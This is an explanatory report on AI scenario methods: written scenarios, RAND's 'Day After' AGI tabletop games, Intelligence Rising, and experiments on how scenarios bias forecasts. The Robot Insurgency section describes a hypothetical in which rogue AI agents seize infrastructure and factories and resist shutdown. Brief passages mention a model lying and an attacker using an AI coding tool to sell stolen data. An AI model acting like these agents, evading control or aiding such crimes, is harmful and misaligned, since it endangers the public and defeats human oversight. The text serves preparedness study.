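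Participants had to imagine living in these futures and explain how the world got there. They discussed the key actions between 2025 and 2030, how later events unfolded, and which surprises helped or got in the way. To keep the answers realistic, the organisers added three case studies from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, about machines that replaced workers, the economic effects of technologies such as electricity, and the power of monopolies. The first included the "Engels pause", a period in industrial Britain when output grew but wages lagged far behind. Anyone whose path to 2045 has workers sharing the gains from AI then has to explain what would prevent wages from lagging again.

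The discussion produced several areas for action: more flexible regulation, closer work between government and industry, attention to monopolies, and international cooperation to keep rules from fragmenting. A well-informed committee could have listed these without imagining the world in 2045. They are also too general to test against a scenario. Testing "flexible regulation", for example, would require specifying which agency may change which rule and what a company would do in response.

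Lempert and colleagues think the historical case studies widened participants' imagination and made the discussion more realistic, but they present the workshop as a pilot. Most participants had some prior connection with the organisers, and no comparison group went without the case studies. Lempert and colleagues recommend that in future workshops participants write the scenarios themselves, the scenarios contain more detail and data, a wider range of people attend, and organisers plan from the start to measure whether the case studies help.

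The labour ministry could use the two methods in sequence. Backcasting would give it a list of steps, such as a law in 2027 and new software by 2029. The ministry could then run the story forward from the law and ask whether the software supplier, the opposition and the employers would behave as the schedule requires.

### What a success story proves

The AI Futures Project compares a written scenario to the blueprint a builder submits when bidding for a contract. A client should reject a builder who can't produce a blueprint, but a blueprint alone isn't enough reason to hire the builder. Likewise, a plausible story of how a policy would succeed is a minimum requirement for that policy.

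Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and used to work for the British government, thinks the requirement is too easy to meet, because a writer can easily design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. Plan A replies that this is very difficult, because appealing ideas, once written up, often contradicted another part of the plan. Both claims can be true, because consistency limits how the parts of a plan fit together, as the missing verification technology showed, but does much less to limit how much good luck the story assumes. A story in which China accepts quickly and no crisis over Taiwan interrupts the talks is consistent, and Krier complains that the plan doesn't say what happens to Taiwan.

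A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an official gives a plan a 30% chance of working if a government adopts it. A skilled writer who favours the plan can produce a plausible success story for 95% of plans that would work, and also for 60% of plans that wouldn't, by choosing helpful events. If the writer succeeds, the official should raise her estimate to

(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 40%.

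If the writer fails, she should lower it to about 5%. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Who writes the story | Success stories for plans that would work | Success stories for plans that wouldn't | Her estimate after a success story | Her estimate after a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled supporter | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| An unskilled supporter | 70% | 60% | 33% | 24% |
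| A supporter, with opponents choosing how others react | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |

Failing to write a believable scenario in which a plan works is strong evidence against the plan only if the writer would rarely fail with a workable one. Someone who knows little about chip factories may fail to write a believable inspection scheme that an engineer could write in an afternoon. The AI Futures Project recommends outside reviewers, who can point out difficulties the writer has skipped. They could also point out solutions the writer has missed.

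The group concedes other drawbacks. A story can't comfortably include a sentence like "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI", so readers can't tell which events the writer is sure of. They may spend their time disputing details that don't matter. A busy official can read a list of principles much faster than a 90-page scenario. The writer may also become more confident while still confused about parts the story glosses over. The group thinks perhaps the biggest risk is that the writer becomes too attached to one path, since a policy should also work in many other plausible worlds. Notes and summaries help with the first few problems, but attachment to one path is harder to fix and requires writing more scenarios.

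*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) notes that nobody has publicly worked through any competing proposal in nearly as much depth as Plan A, and calls for a large set of competing scenarios. Until those exist, the comparison between plans is lopsided, because the same team worked hardest on a path where Plan A succeeds and wrote the short stories in which its rivals go wrong. Supporters of a shutdown might write a version of Plan S that lasts, and they would probably find different weak points in Plan A.

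The bottom row of the table needs people who want the plan to fail, or at least have their own aims. For AI 2040, these could include a Chinese official deciding whether to sign in 2029, a company about to lose its trade secrets, and an American president who takes office in 2033 after campaigning against the deal.

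## Role-played crises

When the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040*, it had to decide whether China would sign the deal. In a role-played exercise, someone else plays a Chinese official, tries to get what China wants, and may refuse to sign. The organisers write the opening situation and the rules, but the players choose their own moves.

Suppose a labour ministry rehearses a surge in benefit claims. Its analysts have assumed that the government will release emergency money within two weeks. The official playing the finance minister won't sign without new figures on job losses, and the official playing the head of the statistics office says those are due in six weeks. Neither player wants to delay the payments. The analysts now know that their plan needs either a faster count of layoffs or a rule that lets the minister spend on the basis of an estimate. They could easily have missed this if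 they had written both parts themselves.

Role-play is too much trouble for many decisions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) says it suits problems in which the outcome depends on how several parties respond to one another, nobody has a good list of the available choices, and large organisations may have to work together. Role-play is also more useful when the parties' interests conflict. The ministry could choose a software supplier without it, but setting an emergency budget meets most of these conditions.

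Some evidence suggests that interaction improves forecasts. Avin and colleagues cite research in which both experts and novices were very bad at predicting what the parties to a conflict would decide, even when asked to put themselves in the other side's position. Groups who acted out the roles and dealt with each other came much closer. The researchers could compare these predictions with what actually happened, which nobody can yet do for a game about AGI.

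Avin and colleagues also had a rule to stop players from being too cautious. The rule was that about one action in ten should be something the player considers only 10% likely. Players who follow it make surprising moves about as often as they would expect to see them in reality.

### The Day After format

RAND researchers developed the "Day After" exercise in the early 1990s to study the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War, and soon adapted it to attacks on computer networks. Players dealt with a future crisis and its aftermath, then returned to the present and discussed what the government should do before such a crisis could happen.

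RAND now uses a modified version for AGI, on a platform called Infinite Potential. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Nobody knows what form AGI's effects will take, so they expect American policy to develop mostly in response to particular incidents rather than through laws passed in advance. The government can still prepare for those incidents by working out what it would need to know and be able to do, and which plans it should already have written.

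In each tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers discussing a scripted crisis. The exercise takes two hours, has 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation from them, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. The crisis happens 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. This setting is close to that of Karnofsky's nearcasting and has the same advantage of letting people discuss agencies and laws they know. Only some sessions still include the return to the present.

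### A session of Robot Insurgency

In Robot Insurgency, the players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet members and agency heads who advise the president on national security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Each player represents a department's interests but doesn't have to imitate its head.

An expert begins by briefing the committee on a huge cyberattack. Someone has taken over self-driving cars, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power plants. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and an intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The committee has to decide how to respond. Its options include military action against a suspected state and shutting down digital systems at home.

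In all four sessions that Smith and colleagues describe, the discussion turned on who had done it. The players' preferred responses were incompatible:

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
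| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly across borders | Necessary partner |

The United States can't easily mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait and ask for its close cooperation in the same week. Players therefore wanted the government to invest in quickly tracing AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

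Players in every session doubted that the government could shut down all the affected systems, and they wanted to know which ones it could switch off separately. To do that, officials would need to know what equipment was in use and who operated it, and they would need the cooperation of manufacturers, some of them abroad. A switch that works through software may be useless once an attacker controls the software, so some players suggested building physical switches into the machines. Two groups discussed the civil rights problems this could create.

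The committee meets again a week later in the story. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. Nobody controls these agents, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They haven't communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

All four groups now wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They also said that cooperation with China was vital and that a private channel for discussing rogue AI should exist before any crisis. Some wanted to better understand what a rogue AI might be trying to achieve, because without knowing this they couldn't judge whether to negotiate with it.

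In two sessions the players also disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to help by destroying dangerous machines, as in a civil defence campaign. Others replied that civilians could wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Both groups agreed that the government would need a message ready, but neither settled what the government should ask people to do.

The session ends with a recommendation to the president and a discussion of whether the committee's first response was right. Smith and colleagues focus on the disputes and missing capabilities, and don't tally the recommendations. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread this far, so they prioritised work the government could do earlier: a team able to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a detailed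 plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines.

The second briefing is scripted in advance, so a committee that recommended isolating every suspect data centre in the first half still learns in the second that the agents have spread everywhere. Players can find out that they would have needed a shutdown plan, but not whether their plan would have worked.

The players are also all on the same side. The Treasury and the military may argue, but China, the AI companies and the AI agents only follow a script. The exercise is therefore good for showing how one government might get stuck, but much less so for showing how a rival would react. If someone in another room had played the Chinese leadership, an American mobilisation in the first half might have ended any chance of cooperation in the second.

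### Who played

The four sessions had 50 players, 17 of whom were current or former government officials. The fourth group consisted entirely of 11 of these officials, while the third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. All four groups asked for a way to shut down selected systems. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, because a junior analyst and a former deputy secretary probably don't share the same professional habits.

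RAND had invited all the participants, though, and looked mainly for people who worked on AI policy or national security, or had shown an interest in AI. They included officials from the Treasury and the Commerce Department, diplomats and intelligence staff. Power station managers, who know how long a plant takes to restart, might have been more reluctant to disconnect anything.

RAND's observers also influenced the findings. Notetakers recorded the capabilities that players asked for and those that the discussion implied. If players spent ten minutes wondering who had built the agents, the notetakers could record a need for better attribution even if nobody had proposed it. This is a sensible way to get practical lessons from a conversation, but other analysts could draw up a different list from the same notes.

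### Other games in the series

According to RAND's Girven, the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours, by the time RAND published its first report on these games. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the number of sessions has since reached the hundreds. Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

RAND's reports on four sets of games cover 46 sessions:

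| Scenario | Sessions | Crisis | What players emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China races for AGI, and then an American company says it has it | The government must be able to judge claims about AI for itself |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents | The government must find out quickly who is responsible |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Misuse of AI contributes to a pandemic | Better biological surveillance and early warning |
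| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 | AGI disrupts the economy and society | Job losses could overwhelm safety nets |

The Two Moonshots scenario begins with an intelligence report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second half, a leading American company says its system has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. They also considered giving AI companies access to government data, including classified data.

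The players disagreed about whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage, an assumption that Pavel and colleagues had already questioned in RAND's eight AGI futures. Players who thought it would were more willing to risk destabilising relations with China and to bypass the government's normal procedures to act in time. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

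Better evidence about the first-mover advantage might not settle the policy dispute, since a player who already favours confrontation may come to believe in the advantage because it supports that view. To test this, before anyone discusses China, the organisers could have players write down how long they expect a lead to last. They could then give half the groups evidence that followers catch up quickly and see whether those groups' recommendations differ from the others'.

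Viral Uplift had 119 participants across ten sessions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) found that recommendations depended on whether players thought AI merely increased existing biological threats or changed them fundamentally. Players also debated whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. Better surveillance came out as the most important need, perhaps because health officials have to detect an outbreak early whether or not AI contributed to it.

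The labour ministry would be most interested in the 26 economic and civil society games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) reports that in nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and that existing safety nets might not cope. It concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government currently has.

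This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the games begin with AGI disrupting the economy. Even if nearly all players agreed that safety nets couldn't cope with fast displacement, that would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect displacement to be slow.

RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) examines what businesses and civil society groups could do about AI risks when governments act too slowly. It combines five tabletop exercises with a literature review and interviews with practitioners. This seems a good use of a game, since an interviewee who has led a company through a crisis can say whether an idea from the exercise would work.

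### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a longer game in which participants also play the rivals. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began experimenting with it in 2017 as a free-form role-play. The structured version has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. In a 2020 version, the teams played the US and Chinese governments, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent, with two players per team.

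The teams negotiate, then choose their moves for the turn without knowing what the others have chosen. Each team can take two policy actions of its own invention, such as proposing a treaty or hiring away a rival's staff, and divides its research effort among technologies. The technologies form a tree, so a team has to develop earlier ones before it can work on later ones. The facilitator works out the results of all the moves together, using each team's budget and its scores for "soft power", "hard power" and "cyber power".

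These rules create a problem that can't arise in Robot Insurgency. A team that would like to slow down for safety has to commit before it knows whether its rivals will slow down too. If they don't, it has given up part of its lead for nothing. All the players may say during the negotiation that they want a slower pace and then spend their research effort on going faster.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, collected lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours, or between four and five hours each. The facilitators' main lessons were that:

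- races to develop AI are destabilising
- international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe
- the interests of companies and their governments are hard to reconcile
- AI capabilities can change very quickly

Several storylines recurred. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could completely change the course of a game.

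The lessons are plausible, but partly built into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe its conditions as resembling a race to advanced AI, and one of its two purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. "Cyber power" is one of the few things the game measures, so players were unlikely to ignore it. The finding about agreements seems more informative, because players had to invent and negotiate the agreements themselves. It suggests that the labour ministry, or anyone else relying on an international deal, should ask what would happen in the year after the signing.

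The lessons also come from the memories of three senior facilitators, gathered by a specialist in structured interviews. Experienced facilitators notice things that a player in one game can't, but they are also likely to remember the game in which a treaty collapsed over a stolen model better than the three in which little happened. A log of the turns in which each agreement began and ended would show how often treaties collapsed.

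Facilitators have most influence in the free-form version, where they decide what each action achieves. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the results then depend heavily on the facilitator's worldview. In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. By 2035, unemployment was 17.1%, but a universal basic income and other social services kept most people content, and China was about to found a small city on Mars. The labour ministry shouldn't use the 17.1% for anything, because the facilitator decided how technology advanced and what the players' actions led to, and the figure reflects that person's idea of a plausible 2035. Players could dispute the facilitator's decisions in a debriefing after each game, which at least exposed the underlying assumptions to criticism.

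Structured rules make the game less dependent on one person's judgement but add luck. In the 2020 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of research talent it put into a project. If a project needed at least one six to succeed, a team with three dice would have a 42% chance (1 − (5/6)³ ≈ 0.42) and a team with six dice would have a 67% chance. Two groups could make the same decisions and reach advanced AI in different years. To learn what the decisions contributed, the organisers would have to replay the same choices with new rolls, or use fixed probabilities and calculate the average result.

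Under the classification Gruetzemacher and colleagues use, RAND's sessions are closer to "decision games", in which players answer a prompt and explain their reasons, than to games in which earlier moves affect later events. A decision game is quick to write, and many groups can play the same version. Games like Intelligence Rising take longer and are harder to compare, but a bad decision can cause problems later for the players who made it. For its claims surge, the ministry could run a decision game with several regional offices, then a single longer game with employers and unions as separate teams.

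### Games that feed a written scenario

The AI Futures Project uses tabletop exercises mainly as source material for its publications. About 25 exercises informed *AI 2027*, and the group lists tabletop exercises among the sources for *Plan A*, along with discussions with policymakers and experts at AI companies.

Role-playing a crisis can correct an author's blind spots. If an author expects a company to stop when it discovers that its model is lying, but the people playing the company keep going in game after game, the author has to explain the difference or change the story. The author still chooses which moves to keep, though, and may leave out a realistic event, such as talks collapsing over a minor insult, because it would make a poor chapter.

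A policy scenario such as *Plan A* needs players who will try to break it. Someone who supports the deal and agrees to play China may refuse once or twice for show and then sign. A former trade negotiator told to get the best terms for China would be a better test, especially if they could hide chips and the other players had to catch them. The organisers could also publish how many groups kept the deal and what ended it in the others. These figures would show which clauses needed work, though not how likely the deal would be to survive in reality.

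### Companies rehearse a public revolt

AI companies now run their own exercises. On 9 October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians would react to an AI disaster. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

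OpenAI said that its teams discuss a range of possible scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, however, many senior researchers and executives do think a major incident is inevitable, and many industry insiders expect one within six to 12 months, or by October 2027 at the latest. The companies' exercises aren't evidence that an incident is more likely.

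The companies' planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut AI down. The planners expected a shutdown to be difficult, because AI investment supports much of the economy and people can already download many capable models. Democrats did win both houses of Congress in November. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Those measures fall short of a shutdown, but the disaster in the companies' scenario hasn't happened.

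These rehearsals resemble RAND's but serve different interests. Robot Insurgency examines what a government needs to protect people. Curi writes that the companies' planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws politicians turn to after a disaster. A company may believe that its preferred law is also the best one, but it has an obvious reason to treat the public's anger in its rehearsals as a problem to manage, while a victim of the attack might consider that anger justified.

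Blame could also be harder to assign than such a script assumes. Curi mentions a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which a hacker allegedly stole data on tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker used tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, and asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding somewhere to sell the data. An exercise about that case would need at least two AI companies, each with a reason to blame the other.

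In *The Day After 2* (2026), Lawson objects that American debates about cybersecurity have followed the same script for thirty years. In that script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards, unless fear of the scenario makes it act sooner. The press then treats serious people's worry as evidence that the threat is real. This objection is a good reason to ask what independent evidence supports a scenario, but even many false alarms about one technology don't show that a warning about another is false. Organisers could test the assumption that the public will panic more directly by inviting randomly chosen people to play the public, instead of leaving executives or officials to imagine how the public would behave.

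### Counting what players do

Even with dozens of sessions on record, the share of games that end in a given outcome isn't the probability of that outcome in reality, because the choice of players alone could change it a great deal. Suppose players reach an international agreement in 30 of 43 games, or about 70%. If groups who already worry about AI reach an agreement in 80% of games and other groups in 40%, the organisers will get 70% when three-quarters of their groups are worried, since 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. If only a quarter are worried, they will get 50%, even though the game and the world are the same.

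Running more sessions doesn't solve this, because a thousand games with the same kind of guests would give a very precise estimate of how such guests play this particular script. The sessions also aren't entirely independent, because Smith and colleagues made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs, based on what had produced a sharper discussion. Later groups may therefore have argued about attribution partly because earlier groups had.

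Counts can also hide the most important remark. Only one of the four Robot Insurgency groups pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks. Yet all four recommended large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, which depends on those networks. If that group was right, the other three recommended coordination that might have been impossible. An analyst who ranked needs by how many groups mentioned them would put secure communications near the bottom.

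When a role-played crisis suggests that the government lacks a legal power, the gap is relatively easy to confirm. If players can't say which agency may order a manufacturer to disable its delivery robots, a government lawyer can look up the answer afterwards, however many groups noticed the problem. Dilemmas that recur across groups also deserve attention. If groups of officials and groups of junior analysts all want both to threaten China and to ask for its help, the conflict probably comes from the situation rather than the players' personalities, although the briefing they all heard may have contributed.

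None of this shows that the game was necessary, since the same officials might have produced the same list for much less money after reading the briefing alone for two hours. Organisers could test this by randomly assigning half the participants to play and half to write, then asking judges to compare the lists without knowing which half produced each one.

A comparison could also show whether a proposed capability helps. Smith and colleagues suggest that future players of Robot Insurgency might be able to trace the attack quickly, or might play a version in which the government has already invested in protecting infrastructure. Suppose ten groups play, five of them with the tracing tool, and two groups threaten the wrong country, both without the tool. If the tool made no difference, both would still be groups without it 22% of the time (5/10 × 4/9). RAND would need more groups or a bigger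 difference to rule out luck.

The labour ministry can run a few two-hour sessions, but probably not fifty. It should invite someone from the statistics office, someone from a large employer and someone who has recently waited for a benefit payment, and let the employer's representative do what suits the company. Afterwards it should ask its lawyers whether the finance minister really has to wait six weeks for the figures, rather than report that three out of four groups ran out of money.

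## Experiments on how scenarios affect judgement

Officials who role-play a crisis for two hours or read a long timeline of future events may come to see the scenario's events as more likely, even if they learn no new facts. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly by giving similar groups different texts or tasks and comparing their answers.

### An invasion of Poland

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations would both happen that year. The average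 estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

These averages can't both be right. Every future in which the Soviet Union invades Poland and relations break down is also a future in which relations break down. Relations could also break down over Berlin or a spy scandal, so a suspension from any cause has to be at least as likely as a suspension together with an invasion:

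P(invasion and suspension) ≤ P(suspension)

Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance of happening and would lead to a suspension 30% of the time. The chance of both is then 0.3%. If other causes add 0.1%, the chance of a suspension is 0.4%. Tversky and Kahneman call the mistake of rating both events together as more likely than a suspension from any cause the conjunction fallacy. They think people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause happened, which is 30% here, and that this high figure raises their estimate for both.

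They found the same pattern with other outcomes, including among 245 students in Vancouver:

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union also invades Poland: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices also rise dramatically: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |

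People seem more likely to judge two events together more probable than one of them alone when the events are linked. In another experiment, students read about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had suffered a heart attack than that he had suffered a heart attack. When the age was that of a different, unrelated man, only 29% made the equivalent mistake.

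In problems about crimes, a suggested motive usually made an act seem more likely if the motive explained the act reasonably well, seemed fairly likely in itself and was not the first one people would have thought of. Scenario writers look for causes of this kind. For example, the theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* explains why China is so close behind, sounds believable and would not occur to every reader.

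Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted himself, and the experiment doesn't show which group was wrong. The people who read about Poland may have found the story too convincing. Or the others may not have thought of Poland, in which case their estimate of 0.14% was too low and the scenario usefully reminded people of a real danger. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation allows for both errors.

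A planner can deal with this by returning to the general question. Suppose an analyst at the labour ministry puts the chance that claims offices will be overloaded by 2030 at 5%. She then reads a story in which the banks stop hiring and the offices are overloaded, and puts the chance of that story at 15%. She has to raise the first figure or lower the second, because the story can't be more likely than the overload it includes. She should probably raise the first if she learned something from the story about how banks hire, but she should lower the second if the story was convincing only because it was well told.

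Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. One reason is that stories work best for outcomes reached through a series of likely steps. A plan with ten steps, each 80% likely to work, will probably fail. But a single good story can describe how it succeeds, while it would take ten to describe how it fails, one for each step that could go wrong.

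### Imagining an event

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In another experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

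Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined event, and their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it. This suggests that imagining an event makes it seem more likely because it becomes easier to picture, not because people find reasons for it. The heart-attack experiment suggests that reasons do matter, since the link between age and illness clearly made a difference there. Perhaps people who imagine an event think of some causes without being asked.

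In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, 1982), people who imagined themselves winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In another experiment, people either imagined having cable television, which was still new to many households, or just received information about it. Those who imagined it rated their likelihood of subscribing at 4.53 on average, compared with 3.37 for the others. Imagining it also affected what people later did.

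Imagining cable television may tell someone whether she would enjoy it, so some of that change could be reasonable, but imagining an arrest tells her very little about whether she will be arrested. Role-playing a crisis probably has both effects. An official who acts out a surge in claims learns something useful about how her office would struggle, but almost nothing about whether the surge will happen.

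### Confidence with more than one scenario

Planners usually try to avoid becoming attached to one story by writing several that conflict. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, describes this as using one bias to counter another. People believe detailed stories too readily, so a few with different endings may reduce their overconfidence in a single forecast.

Schoemaker had MBA students choose strategic issues and forecast related quantities, such as market share or profit margin, with a range around each forecast. The students widened their ranges after working with scenarios. For example, a student might have widened a market share range from 18–22% to 14–26%. Wider ranges are an improvement only if the original ones were too narrow, as people's ranges often are.

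In Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), 186 participants read one scenario, two or none, and then forecast a quantity, such as the murder rate in Chicago, over the next fifty years. People who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than people who read none. People who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than people who read one.

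Unlike Kuhn and Sniezek, Schoemaker had no comparison group without scenarios, and his students knew their subjects better than Kuhn and Sniezek's participants did. Schoemaker also measured the width of ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek found a rise in confidence ratings. They measured ranges separately and found that these depended on the number and type of scenarios. The results may therefore conflict less than they appear to, because a person can widen her range and feel surer of her forecast at the same time. The labour ministry should be careful with feedback forms that ask whether a workshop made people more confident about the future, since a yes could mean that they understand their uncertainty better or have stopped noticing it.

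### Freight planners change their minds

Most of these experiments used students, who had nothing at stake. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied transport executives, government planners and other experts at three workshops. American transport agencies held the workshops to help choose investments for the next 30 years, and told participants that they would consider their answers when planning.

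Each expert first said which investments the agency should make and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. Each group spent the morning on its own scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. The experts then answered the original questions again, heard about the other scenarios after lunch, and answered a third time.

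At a seaport with 15 possible investments, 69.5% of the judgements had changed by the end of the day. Average confidence barely moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%, because some people had become more confident and others less. Phadnis and colleagues conclude that using several scenarios doesn't generally raise or lower experts' confidence, which conflicts with both earlier studies.

The morning's answers are more worrying, because the scenario each expert was assigned by chance influenced their views about what a port should build for the next 30 years. When experts at the port changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, they became more favourable to it 62.9% of the time, compared with 47.2% for all changed judgements. When the group had found the investment wasteful, they became less favourable 68.6% of the time, compared with 52.8% overall. These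 figures may somewhat overstate the effect, because each expert's own vote counted towards whether the investment was classed as useful or wasteful.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether seeing several scenarios made people prefer flexible plans. Twenty-seven experts each chose among four ways to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure, from committing to specific projects to setting aside money for a whole category:

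| | Before | After several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Least flexible: carry out specific projects | 65.2% | 50.1% |
| Second option | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| Third option | 12.3% | 23.1% |
| Most flexible: allocate funds to the category | 7.4% | 11.4% |

Planners hope for this kind of change, though half of the recommendations were still for the least flexible option. No group spent the day discussing freight without scenarios, so the discussion alone could have caused some of the change. The questionnaire also included a note that the options differed in flexibility, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers hoped for. The 351 recommendations came from only 27 people, so they provide less evidence than 351 independent answers would.

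Experts were much less likely to change the judgements they began with the most confidence in. In the first two workshops, working through one scenario changed about 36% of these judgements, compared with 56% and 71% of all judgements. Some of these experts may have been right. Others may have had no reason to change because their scenario resembled the future they already expected.

### Choices in the laboratory

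Laboratory experiments with proper comparison groups also suggest that scenarios can improve decisions. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. For example, a minister might approve a programme when told that "90% of workers will keep their jobs" but reject it when told that "10% of workers will lose their jobs". Scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated the quality of their own decisions, so the improvement in quality partly reflects their liking for the method.

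In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using software that presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but people using scenarios were significantly more likely to choose a robust strategy. This seems to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

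Whether that is an improvement depends on the decision. In the labour ministry's payoff table, considering very fast progress rules out waiting, but it could also lead an official to choose the large commitment when monitoring would be enough. The same habit can correct a neglect of disasters or cause too much spending on preparing for them.

*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) describes a business simulation in which players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Those who imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had been very successful with the old strategy. Together with the freight workshops, this suggests that scenarios have the least effect on people with a strong record or firm opinions, who are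 often the people in charge. However, the simulation was designed to reward switching. In a game where the old strategy still worked, a willingness to switch could have cost players money.

### Probabilities that add up to more than 100%

Considering more possibilities can also make people worse at judging them. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events over almost 20 years. According to Collins, the experts typically rated three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, with ratings that added up to ten.

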